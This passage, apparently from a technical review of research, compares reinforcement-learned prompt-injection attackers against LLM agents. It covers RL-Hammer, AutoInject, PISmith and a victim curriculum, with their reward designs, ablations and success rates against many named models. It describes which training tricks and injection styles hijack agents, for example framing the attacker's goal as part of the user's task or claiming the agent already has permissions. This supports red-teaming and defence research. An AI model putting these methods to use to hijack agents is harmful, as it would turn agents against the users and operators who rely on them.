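If three injections in a group of eight fail on both victims, four hijack only the easy one and one hijacks both, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is again about 0.331. The advantages are roughly $-1.13$ for the failures, $+0.38$ for the four partial successes and $+1.89$ for the injection that hijacked both. Training therefore moves the attacker towards injections that hijack at least one victim, and five times as strongly towards the one that hijacks both. A "hard" reward, presumably one given only for hijacking both, would have assigned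 the four partial successes the same negative advantage as the complete failures. In the ablation, attackers trained with the hard reward learned much more slowly and ended up much weaker.

The easy victim helps only while the attacker still sometimes fails to hijack it. If all eight injections hijack the easy victim and none hijacks the hard one, they all earn 0.5 and the advantages return to zero. The attacker therefore needs to find something that also works on the hard victim before it succeeds on the easy one every time. This fits the observation that transferable strategies appeared in the middle of training.

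The test results show why the hard victim has to be present. An attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 0% of attacks on GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded in 98%. The gap is smaller for Meta-SecAlign-8B, 43% against 98%, probably because that model is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attacker that already succeeds 43% of the time has many successes to learn from, so the two-stage plan might have worked for this victim.

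Yin and colleagues object that joint training takes more resources and may give the attacker conflicting signals, because an attack that fools an undefended model may not fool a defended one. They suggest this may explain RL-Hammer's weaker results on some question-answering tasks. The results were closer on InjecAgent, where RL-Hammer came within one point of their method against Meta-SecAlign-8B and within nine against GPT-5-nano. Several later systems address sparse rewards without using a second victim model.

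### Keeping the output short

The third change is a format rule. The attacker must put its injection between special markers, and an attempt earns a reward only if it follows this format and hijacks a victim. Without the rule, outputs became extremely long and repeated the goal, sometimes degenerating into random tokens. The objective may encourage long outputs because it divides by length, so it penalizes each token of a long failed attempt less than each token of a short one.

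Wen and colleagues also tried adding a separate reward for correct formatting. Even when that reward had a very low weight, the attacker quickly learned to produce correctly formatted outputs that failed to hijack the agent. Correct formatting is easy and a successful hijack is rare, so formatting would have accounted for most of the reward differences within the early groups, which GRPO uses to update the attacker.

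### How often it works

The table gives ASR, in percent, on 100 InjecAgent test cases. An attack succeeded only if the victim called the attacker's tool with the right parameters. In each row, the attacker had trained on that victim, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the easy victim.

| Victim | Attacker's goal, unaltered | Llama attacker before training | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31 | 25 | 100 |
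| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Before training, the attacker model did about as well as the plain goal. It scored one point higher against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six points lower against Llama, and the same against the rest. So almost all of the attacker's success comes from training. AdvWeb needs some successful drafts to start from, so it would probably have failed against most of these victims.

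Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reaches at least 80% on every victim, but their own figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. The GPT-5 result also required training the attacker on GPT-5-mini as well as GPT-5 and Llama. Yet that attacker hijacked GPT-5-mini only 29% of the time, so the three victims were not simply ordered from easy to hard. The 72% success rate against GPT-5 comes from 100 test cases, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way.

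The split between training and test cases matters more than the margin of error. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a defence paper that reuses the data split released with RL-Hammer's code, describes the split as a random division of the 510 direct-harm cases. The training set has 310 of those cases, so practically every one of the 30 attacker goals must appear in it. RL-Hammer's attacker model sees only the goal, so at test time it wrote injections for goals it had already practised on, and only the pairing with the user's task was new. The headline figures therefore show that its injections still work when the user's task changes, but not that it can handle a new goal. It may well be able to, because Wen and colleagues found that the model often settled on fixed sentences to put before and after the goal, and these would fit almost any goal. They remark that an attacker could reuse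 those sentences without the model.

On AgentDojo, where the agent can use all of the environment's tools, attacks succeeded much less often. RL-Hammer hijacked GPT-4o in 51% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26%, while the best hand-written template that Wen and colleagues tried reached 21% and 12%. RL-Hammer's success rates were about 80% (GPT-4o) and 65% (Claude) of the rates at which the agents achieved the same goals when the user asked for them directly.

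RL-Hammer was weaker on AgentDojo when Ma and colleagues trained it for less time, giving it and three other earlier attacks the same small budget as their own method. It hijacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini in at most 23.1% of cases, the rate achieved by the best of the four. When they trained it on its published schedule, its success rose against nearly every defence they tried.

RL-Hammer's highest scores on a second benchmark, 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test jailbreaks. These scores don't measure agent hijacking, because no tool calls took place and another language model judged only whether each reply was harmful. Against Claude, the same training method scored 97% on AdvBench, 83% on InjecAgent and 26% on AgentDojo, so RL-Hammer's success rate is hard to interpret unless the benchmark is named.

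### Who could actually train it?

Chen and colleagues object that RL-Hammer assumes too much access. As they describe it, the method puts a weaker model into the target's environment to get more frequent feedback, but a real attacker can rarely get into the target system. For example, someone who leaves text on a web page can't replace the model behind a stranger's email agent with a weaker one.

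Taken literally, the objection goes a little too far, because the reward requires both victims to run on the same injection but not in the same place. InjecAgent's victims only read a prepared transcript, which anyone can give to an open Llama model on their own computer. But someone attacking a deployed product usually doesn't know its system message, its full set of tools or what its users ask for, so they would have to build an imitation for the weaker model to work in. The less the imitation resembles the product, the less the attacker can learn about the real target from a success there.

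An outsider would also have trouble collecting rewards from the target. In the setting that Ma and colleagues consider realistic, an attacker who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive but can't tell how many attempts failed. GRPO needs a score for every injection in the group. If no payment arrives, the agent may have resisted the injection, or no agent may have read it yet, and recording the second case as a failure would train the attacker model on a false score. Training also takes many queries, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice them and ban the account.

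None of this is a problem for a developer testing its own agent, because the developer owns the environment, can run any model in it, and can see the outcome of every attempt. Chen and colleagues make the same argument for their own method, AutoInject, which can use a signal that shows whether the user's task succeeded. Outsiders seldom see that signal, but Chen and colleagues argue that using it is realistic for attackers who control the environment and for developers running stress tests. This argument applies equally well to RL-Hammer's second victim.

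Researchers who build defences already use RL-Hammer in this way. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* trains a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each model it evaluates, weighting that model three times as heavily in the reward as the weaker Llama ($\alpha=0.75$ in the notation above). *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds learned gates to a model's attention mechanism as a defence, compares attackers trained against that defence and against SecAlign. In its examples, the attacker trained against SecAlign wrote long injections that kept restating the request, while the one trained against the new defence wrote shorter injections claiming that the agent already had the necessary permissions. The examples are few, but they show the attacker adjusting its style to the defence, which a fixed list of test injections cannot do.

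The access assumption therefore limits what RL-Hammer's results show, but they are still useful to developers. The 72% success rate against GPT-5 shows that training could find weaknesses in a model that resisted every untrained attack in the comparison. It is a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker who can only post a product review and wait for an agent to read it.

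## How can an attacker learn when nearly every attempt fails?

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, so with a reward of 1 or 0, a useful group needs at least one success and at least one failure. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, a follow-up to *PISmith* with the same first author, call such a group informative. If every attempt at a case has the same independent chance $s$ of success, the probability that a group of $K$ attempts is informative is

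$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The term $(1-s)^K$ is the chance that all the attempts fail, and $s^K$ is the chance that they all succeed. For groups of 15, the size PISmith uses, the table shows the result and the average number of victim runs needed to get one informative group.

| Success rate per attempt | Informative groups | Victim runs per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 19 |
| 1% | 14% | 107 |
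| 0.1% | 1.5% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups bring little benefit when success is this rare, because the attacker still needs roughly $1/s$ attempts to see one success.

The success rate also varies between cases, so the overall share of informative groups is the average of the formula across cases. If every case has a 1% success rate, 14% of groups are informative. If the attacker succeeds half the time on one case in fifty and never on the rest, its overall success rate is still 1%, but only about 2% of groups are informative, and all of them come from the same few cases.

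### Entropy collapse

An attacker that does find a few early successes can fix on them and stop exploring. Researchers track this through the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At each position in the text, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_\phi(v\mid\text{text so far})\,\log\pi_\phi(v\mid\text{text so far})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, averages this over all the tokens generated in a training step. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, an 80–20 choice has 0.50, and a certain choice has 0.

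When GRPO makes the tokens of a successful injection more likely, it makes the alternatives less likely. Later attempts then resemble that injection more closely, so the attacker is less likely to find a better one. Yin and colleagues describe how this leads to entropy collapse when the victim is hard to hijack. The attacker repeats wording that worked once or twice but fails on most other cases, and whole groups of attempts fail, which leaves no training signal. In their run of plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, entropy collapsed while the average reward stayed near zero.

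Entropy also collapses when models are trained for tasks other than attacks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *EEPO* (2025) found that entropy collapsed within the first few steps even with a fixed bonus for keeping it high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) looked for the cause by training models on only some of their tokens. Entropy collapsed most when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and stayed high when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

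That result matters for attackers because GRPO gives its largest positive advantages to rare successes, so the attempts the attacker learns most from are also the most likely to narrow the range of what it writes. Narrowing can happen in successful training too. *PIPETTE* (2026), which pairs trained attackers with defensive training, warns that standard GRPO can converge on a small, repetitive set of injections that work.

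### AutoInject compares failures with each other

Chen and colleagues' AutoInject gets a training signal from failed attempts by using another language model to judge which ones look more promising. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single pair of user task and attacker goal. The Qwen model writes suffixes of at most 30 tokens in groups of eight, and the software attaches each suffix to a fixed AgentDojo template that presents the attacker's instruction as a message from the user. Training ends after 260 attempts, or earlier if one achieves the attacker's goal and leaves the user's task intact.

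A budget of 260 attempts is small for a hard case. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is only 23%. Training also stops at the first complete success, so AutoInject can't build on it as an attacker trained across many cases would. Nearly everything it learns has to come from partial results and the second model's judgments.

This second model, the feedback model, is usually GPT-4o-mini. It reads the user's task, the attacker's goal, the new suffix and the best suffix so far, reasons about which suffix is more likely to work, and answers 1 if it prefers the new one and 0 if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues convert the probabilities that it gives to those two answers into a score, $r_{\text{pref}}$, between 0 and 1. AutoInject still needs only black-box access to the victim, since these probabilities come from the feedback model. The full reward is

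$$R=0.7\,r_{\text{sec}}+0.3\,r_{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and $r_{\text{util}}$ is 1 if it completed the user's task. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.5 after 10% of the query budget, to 0.3 after 30%, and to 0.1 after 50%.

Early in training, the feedback model's preference score can add more to the reward than a successful hijack does. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, a suffix that fails but leaves the user's task intact can earn up to 1.1, while one that hijacks the agent, disrupts the user's task and gets the lowest preference score earns 0.7. Once $\gamma$ has fallen to 0.3, the best possible failure earns 0.6, so every hijack earns more than any failure.

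Lowering $\gamma$ does much less in groups where every attempt fails. GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose eight suffixes fail without disrupting the user's task, and the feedback model gives four of them 0.6 and the other four 0.4. The advantages are $+1$ and $-1$ whether $\gamma$ is 0.8 or 0.1, and they would be the same if the scores were 0.51 and 0.49. When every attempt fails, the feedback model's scores therefore have their full effect on training even if they barely differ. Those scores are based on the text alone, because the feedback model isn't given the victim's response.

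The choice of reference suffix may add to the noise. The published algorithm replaces the reference only when a new suffix earns a higher total reward, and it doesn't recalculate the reference's reward when $\gamma$ falls. The algorithm compares the first suffixes with an empty string, so they may earn close to 1.1 without hijacking anything. In the second half of training, a suffix that hijacks the agent but disrupts the user's task earns at most 0.8, which is too little to replace such a suffix. As written, the algorithm could keep comparing new suffixes with an early failure, though the released code may handle this differently.

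Chen and colleagues tested the parts of AutoInject separately on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Version | GPT-5-nano | 95% interval | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 36.57 | 29.4–44.9 | 97.69 |
| Without feedback | 25.00 | 18.6–32.7 | 95.14 |
| Without GRPO | 19.44 | 13.8–26.7 | 88.32 |
| Without either | 17.36 | 12.0–24.4 | 90.51 |

Without GRPO, the attacker's weights stay frozen, but the feedback model still helps choose the best suffix so far, which the attacker sees in its prompt. On GPT-5-nano, this adds only about two points compared with the version that has neither GRPO nor feedback. With GRPO, feedback adds almost 12 points, so it seems to help mainly as a training reward. It adds less than three points on GPT-4.1-nano, an easier victim against which the attacker gets plenty of real successes.

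Feedback probably helped against GPT-5-nano, but by an uncertain amount. The intervals with and without it overlap, although the gap is about two standard errors in a rough test that treats the two sets of results as independent. AutoInject also does better on Banking than on AgentDojo as a whole, where it succeeded in only 11.49% of cases against GPT-5-nano.

Other researchers have also shown the attacker its best attempt so far, across many cases. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a defence paper, trains an attacker on text tasks using GRPO with groups of 16. When training returns to a case, the prompt includes the best suffix from earlier visits so the attacker can try to improve it.

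### PISmith rewards exploration and rare successes

PISmith, by Yin and colleagues, trains one attacker model across many cases, so a success on one case can help with others. It uses only the 1-or-0 reward and a single victim, without the easier second victim that RL-Hammer relies on. It modifies GRPO by adding an entropy bonus and giving successful attempts more weight, and both changes depend on how often the attacker is succeeding.

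The entropy bonus replaces GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty can be split into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi_\phi)+H(\pi_\phi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training pushes the penalty down, so the first part encourages high entropy, which helps the attacker explore. The second part, the cross-entropy, pulls the attacker back towards text that the starting model would write. Yin and colleagues argue that this pull is harmful because the starting model is a general assistant that knows no effective attacks, so they keep only the first part.

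*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by contrast, found that a small drift penalty helped preserve entropy and kept long training runs stable for models trained to reason. The two conclusions are compatible because an attacker, unlike a reasoning model, doesn't need the general abilities that the penalty protects.

PISmith adjusts both changes using the average reward $\bar r$, which is the share of attempts that succeeded:

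$$u=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\right),\qquad \beta=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,u,\qquad w=1+(w_{\max}-1)\,u$$

The quantity $u$ is 1 when no attempt succeeds and falls to 0 once the success rate reaches the threshold $\tau$, which Yin and colleagues set at 0.5. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the entropy bonus and rises with $u$ from 0.001 to 0.01. The weight $w$ multiplies the advantages of successful attempts and rises with $u$ from 1 to 5, while failures keep their ordinary advantages. At a success rate of 10%, for example, $u$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.0082 and $w$ is 4.2. At 50% and above, successful attempts get no extra weight and only a small entropy bonus remains.

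Too much exploration is also a problem. When every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, so only the entropy bonus trains the model. It would push the model towards random tokens, and incoherent text doesn't persuade an agent. PISmith therefore switches the bonus off whenever entropy reaches 0.5, the level of an 80–20 choice between two tokens. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) gives some independent support for a middle level of entropy. In its experiments on reasoning models, entropy could explode as well as collapse, and performance was best in between.

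In a group of 15 attempts with one success, plain GRPO gives the success an advantage of $+3.74$ and each of the 14 failures $-0.27$. PISmith's success weight multiplies the success's advantage by about 4.5, raising it to $+16.7$. Since the success and the failures carry equal total weight in plain GRPO, the change makes training favour copying what worked over avoiding what didn't. Yin and colleagues instead describe it as stopping failures from dominating the training signal.

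This weighting would be risky by itself, because it strengthens the positive advantages that drive entropy collapse. The ablation bears this out. Yin and colleagues trained each version against Meta-SecAlign-8B and averaged its ASR@1 over 13 benchmarks:

| Version | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Full PISmith | 0.87 |
| Without the success weight | 0.57 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 0.09 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.05 |

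The success weight adds 30 points when combined with the entropy bonus, but without the bonus the attacker does barely better than with plain GRPO. Plain GRPO also keeps the drift penalty, so removing that penalty may explain part of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

All 13 benchmarks are text tasks on which another model judges the victim's reply, so the ablation doesn't measure how much each change helps an attacker hijack an action. The full method does work on single tool calls, with an ASR@1 of 95% against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, but Yin and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately there. On both the text tasks and InjecAgent, every reinforcement-learned attacker's instructions suggested a general strategy, so none had to discover an approach from scratch.

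Other versions of GRPO discard uninformative groups. DAPO, a variant developed for reasoning models, resamples any input whose attempts all earn the same reward. Yin and colleagues point out that this works only if enough inputs are of medium difficulty. Against a strong defence, DAPO would discard almost the whole batch. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would discard more than 98% of groups of 15, by the formula above.

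More varied training cases can also help. For their main AgentDojo test, Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on half of the attacker goals in the office-workspace domain. They then added training cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark built on AgentDojo with longer, open-ended tasks and harmless instructions mixed into the content the agent reads. ASR@1 against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%, and ASR@10 from 38% to 75%. Much of GPT-5-nano's apparent resistance in the first test therefore came from the attacker's narrow training.

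### Training against a sequence of victims

PISmith still needs a first success to learn from. If every advantage in a group is zero, multiplying by five changes nothing. The entropy bonus may vary the attacker's wording, but without a success the attacker gets no signal about which wordings work better. Yin, Jin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. When they trained PISmith directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026, its ASR@10 was 0% on both. RL-Hammer also scored 0%, even though it trains against an easier second victim. Yin, Jin and colleagues didn't test AutoInject, whose feedback model would at least have given different scores to different failures.

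OpenAI has reported success against frontier models with its own trained attacker. Yin, Jin and colleagues say OpenAI has not released the details of the training recipe, although *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the training environments.

A common remedy in reinforcement learning is a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. The earlier PISmith paper considered this impractical for prompt injection, because the difficulty depends mostly on the victim and its defences, which the attacker can't easily adjust. *Climbing the Hill* adjusts the difficulty by changing the victim from stage to stage, while keeping the user tasks, attacker goals, training algorithm and instructions to the attacker model the same. Each stage starts with the weights from the previous one, so the attacker keeps what it learned.

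The procedure for choosing the next victim works as follows:

1. Freeze the current attacker model and run it on the training cases against the candidate victims.
2. Choose the final victim if the attacker succeeds against it at all. Otherwise, choose the most robust candidate on which it has some success.
3. Train the attacker against that victim with PISmith, then repeat until it has trained against the final one.

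If the attacker never succeeds against any candidate victim, the procedure stops, because none of them can provide a first success. The frozen test takes much less compute than running a whole stage of training only to see it fail.

Yin, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on AgentDyn's GitHub cases. They tested it on all 560 AgentDyn cases, which also cover shopping and daily life, with ten attempts per case. The table gives the results in percent.

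| Training | Final victim | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith or RL-Hammer, no curriculum | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3 | 87.5 |
| PISmith or RL-Hammer, no curriculum | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3 | 45.0 |

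Further training against Terra also improved the attacker's results on Luna, to 69.6% at one attempt and 93.8% at ten.

Success depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate victims. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini cut ASR@10 on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, even though the attacker had learned to hijack GPT-4o-mini well. Leaving out Luna cut ASR@10 on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues failed when they trained first on a weak Llama model and then on GPT-4o. Training in sequence can work, but training on an easy victim may teach the attacker habits that are useless against the next one.

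In one example of such habits, Yin, Jin and colleagues gave the same case to the attacker at different points in the curriculum. After training on GPT-4o-mini, it wrote a long, forceful order that cancelled the user's task, which is what robust models learn to reject. After training on GPT-5-nano, it kept the user's task and presented the attacker's goal as a necessary part of it. The later attackers kept that idea but dropped most of the pressure, and the one trained on Terra wrote the shortest injection. The attacker's instructions didn't suggest this strategy, so the attacker presumably learned it from the reward. A single case can't show how consistently the attackers wrote this way, but it gives a plausible reason why GPT-5-nano was the better model to start with.

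A new training stage can start from very little success, as the frozen tests against Terra show. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts, ten on each of the 180 GitHub cases. After further training on Luna, its ASR@1 was 1.9% and its ASR@10 was 6.1%, which gave PISmith enough successes to learn from.

These successes, about 34 attempts (an ASR@1 of 1.9%), came from only about 11 cases (an ASR@10 of 6.1%). If every case had been equally easy, more than 17% would have had at least one success in ten attempts. For groups of 15, the formula would give 25% informative groups if every attempt had a 1.9% chance of success, but the real share was probably closer to 6%. That was still enough to raise ASR@10 on the full benchmark to 45.0%.

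A result of 0 in 1,800 doesn't prove that success was impossible, as Yin, Jin and colleagues acknowledge. It is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.17%, and at that rate about 2.5% of groups would be informative. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra finished with an ASR@1 of 0.9%, so it may have found a few successes late in training. With far more queries, it might have learned without the intermediate stage.

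The headline figures for Luna and Terra include the GitHub cases on which the attacker trained, which make up about a third of the benchmark. Leaving them out lowers the success rate against Terra from 18.3% to about 13% at one attempt, and from 45.0% to about 39% at ten, so the attacker clearly learned something that works outside its training cases. On the AgentDojo benchmark, where it did not train, its success rate against Terra was 10.4% at one attempt and 29.9% at ten. Most of that success was in the Slack domain, where the one-attempt rate was 57.1%, compared with 3.4% to 8.1% in the other three domains.

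More reasoning by the victim provided little protection. On AgentDyn, ASR@10 against Terra was 48.4% at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium (the setting used in the main tests) and 43.6% at high.

### Reusing the attacker on other models

A developer with a new model might not need to repeat the whole curriculum. Yin, Jin and colleagues took the attacker trained on Terra and ran it, without further training, against six models that were not in its curriculum. The table compares its results with those of AgentDyn's standard hand-written template, again in percent.

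| Victim | Template, ASR@1 | Trained attacker, ASR@1 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0 | 6.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.0 | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6 | 49.0 | 87.1 |

The template never hijacked five of these models. The trained attacker hijacked DeepSeek's model in about 71% of attempts and Google's in about 7%, a difference that a developer testing only with the template would have missed. The sixth model, Qwen3.6-27B, had been trained with SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks. It was easier to hijack than the four best-performing models, even though this attacker had never trained against it.

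The result for GPT-6-Luna depends heavily on the type of task. The attacker's ASR@10 was 80.0% on GitHub cases, which supplied its training tasks, but 47.0% on daily-life cases and 15.0% on shopping cases. Without GitHub, the overall ASR@10 would be about 32%. The attacker did worse when both the victim and the type of task were new than when only the victim was new.

An attacker that has some success against a new model can also be trained further on it. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained the Terra attacker further against Muse-Spark-1.2, one of Meta's models, using the same GitHub cases. Its ASR@1 rose from 14.2% to 61.9% and its ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without training on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection, the attacker reached an ASR@1 of 45.4% and an ASR@10 of 73.9% against it, somewhat lower than against Muse-Spark-1.2.

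The researchers couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family. Without that training, the Terra attacker had an ASR@1 of 2.9% and an ASR@10 of 7.3% against Sol on the full benchmark. On the GitHub cases, which were used for training, it reached 7.9% and 16.7%, compared with 1.9% and 6.1% at the start of the Terra stage. A Sol stage would therefore start from higher success rates than the Terra stage did, which makes it look feasible. How far it would raise those rates is unknown.

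## Do trained attackers succeed more often than strings optimized one at a time?

Trained attackers succeed more often than search in most published comparisons, but their lead ranges from zero to more than 97 percentage points. The table gives the main results as attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Benchmark and victim | Trained attacker | Search for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, SeeAct on GPT-4V | AdvAgent 97.5 | GCG 0 |
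| InjecAgent, GPT-5-nano | PISmith 95, RL-Hammer 86 | Strategy 18, TAP 8, PAIR 1 |
| AgentDojo (80 cases), Qwen3-4B | AutoInject 42.5 | Evolutionary search 40.0, TAP 36.6, random mutation 30.0, GCG 23.0 |
| AgentDojo (80 cases), Gemma3-4B | AutoInject 35.0 | Evolutionary search 35.0, random mutation 26.3, GCG 20.2 |
| AgentDojo banking (144 cases), GPT-5-nano | AutoInject 36.6 | Random mutation 16.0, evolutionary search 13.9 |

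The first row comes from Xu and colleagues, the second from Yin and colleagues, and the other three from Chen and colleagues. Strategy, a search from the 2026 test platform PIArena, rewrites an injection using a library of known tactics and refines it after seeing how the defence responds. Random mutation, the simple search, changes 30% of its best string at each step.

All three teams tested their own attackers, and each set up its test differently. Readers therefore can't conclude much from the size of a gap in success rates unless they know what access each attacker had, which model wrote its injections and how many tries it got.

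### Gradient search with and without the victim's weights

GCG needs the target model's weights, which OpenAI hasn't released for GPT-4V, so Xu and colleagues optimized the strings on another model and then tried them on the GPT-4V agent. The strings didn't transfer, and GCG scored 0%. This result doesn't show how AdvAgent would compare with a gradient search that had GPT-4V's weights.

GCG did better on open models. It succeeded in 23.0% of cases on Qwen3-4B, about twice the 11.2% for a plain instruction, and in 20.2% on Gemma3-4B, three times the plain instruction's 6.7%. Random text around the instruction did slightly worse than the instruction alone on both models, so GCG's gain came from the optimization. AutoInject still beat GCG by about 20 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and 15 on Gemma3-4B, even though it had only black-box access. Some of that gap probably comes from GCG's objective,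 which rewards getting the model to agree instead of getting it to make the correct tool call.

### Attackers trained across many cases

The widest gaps under black-box access are on InjecAgent, where Yin and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write the injections for PISmith, RL-Hammer and all three searches. The searches could query the victim dozens of times on each test case, while the trained attackers' ASR@1 measures success in a single attempt. PISmith's ASR@1 was still at least 95% on all four victims. The best search on each victim reached 65% against GPT-4.1-nano, 40% against GPT-4o-mini, 18% against GPT-5-nano and 4% against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

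The trained attackers had two advantages of their own. They had already practised on the attacker goals used in the test, and their instructions suggested a tactic. Yin and colleagues don't mention giving those instructions to any attackers except the reinforcement-learned ones.

Plain GRPO had the same practice and instructions, so comparing against it helps separate these advantages from the effect of better training. The table gives ASR@1 in percent.

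| Victim | Best search | Plain GRPO | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65 | 61 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 46 | 99 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18 | 11 | 95 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 4 | 6 | 99 |

Plain GRPO did about as well as the best search method on every victim, so PISmith's lead can't come from practice, a suggested tactic or reinforcement learning alone. The lead appears only with the changes that PISmith and RL-Hammer make to cope with sparse rewards.

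Search does much better on Yin and colleagues' text tasks, which involve no tool calls. Against an undefended Qwen3-4B, Strategy succeeded in 99% of cases and PISmith in 92% of single attempts. Yin and colleagues also tested seven defences on that model, such as filters and defensive prompts. Strategy beat PISmith's single-attempt rate against four, matched it against one and fell behind against two. PISmith's ASR@10 is the fairer comparison because Strategy tries many candidates per case. By that measure, PISmith led against all seven defences, though often by only a few points.

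Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, Strategy's success rate fell to 21% on the text tasks, while PISmith's ASR@1 was still 87%. The trained attacker's advantage was therefore largest where the victim model's training had made successful attacks rare.

### AutoInject against evolutionary search

On the two small open models, AutoInject and evolutionary search succeeded about equally often. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject succeeded in 34 of 80 cases (42.5%) and evolutionary search in 32 (40.0%). On Gemma3-4B, each succeeded in 28 of 80. There are also too few cases to distinguish TAP from AutoInject. Their 95% intervals on Qwen3-4B overlap, at 27% to 47% for TAP and 32% to 53% for AutoInject.

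Chen and colleagues write that all the optimized attacks had budgets equivalent to AutoInject's, but they took the GCG and TAP results from earlier work by Hofer and colleagues, so they can't have set those two budgets.

Against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases and evolutionary search in 13.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that training matters more as victims get harder to attack. They may be right, but evolutionary search was a weak baseline here. In their ablation, repeatedly sampling from AutoInject's model without any training or feedback succeeded in 17.4% of the same cases. Evolutionary search did no better than this, so selecting and mutating candidates seems to have contributed nothing.

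The model that wrote the mutations is a likely cause. Nasr and colleagues, who designed this search, used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget and allowed 800 queries per case. Chen and colleagues used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 260 queries in their reconstruction, to match AutoInject. They also withheld the victim's written output, which the original search could read.

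Chen and colleagues used the same small model for both methods to isolate the effect of the algorithm, but a small model hurts evolutionary search more than it hurts AutoInject. Evolutionary search improves only if the model can read earlier attempts and work out what to change, which small models do poorly, while AutoInject can adjust its model's weights. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker limited to a 1.5-billion-parameter model does better to train it than to search with it. An attacker who can pay for a frontier model can run a stronger search, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the original evolutionary method probably benefited from using a better model to revise its attempts.

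Their comparison with random mutation covers more victims and cases. Both methods used the same reward and query budget. ASR is again in percent.

| Victim | AutoInject | Random mutation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 34.0 | 949 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 45.8 | 949 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48.0 | 45.0 | 949 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.6 | 34.0 | 949 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.6 | 7.6 | 144 (banking) |
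| GPT-5-nano | 11.5 | 4.8 | 949 |

AutoInject had a higher success rate on all six victim models. It led by only three to five points on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, but its success rate on GPT-5-nano was more than double. The 24-point lead on Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain because Chen and colleagues report exactly 34.04% for random mutation on both Gemini models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

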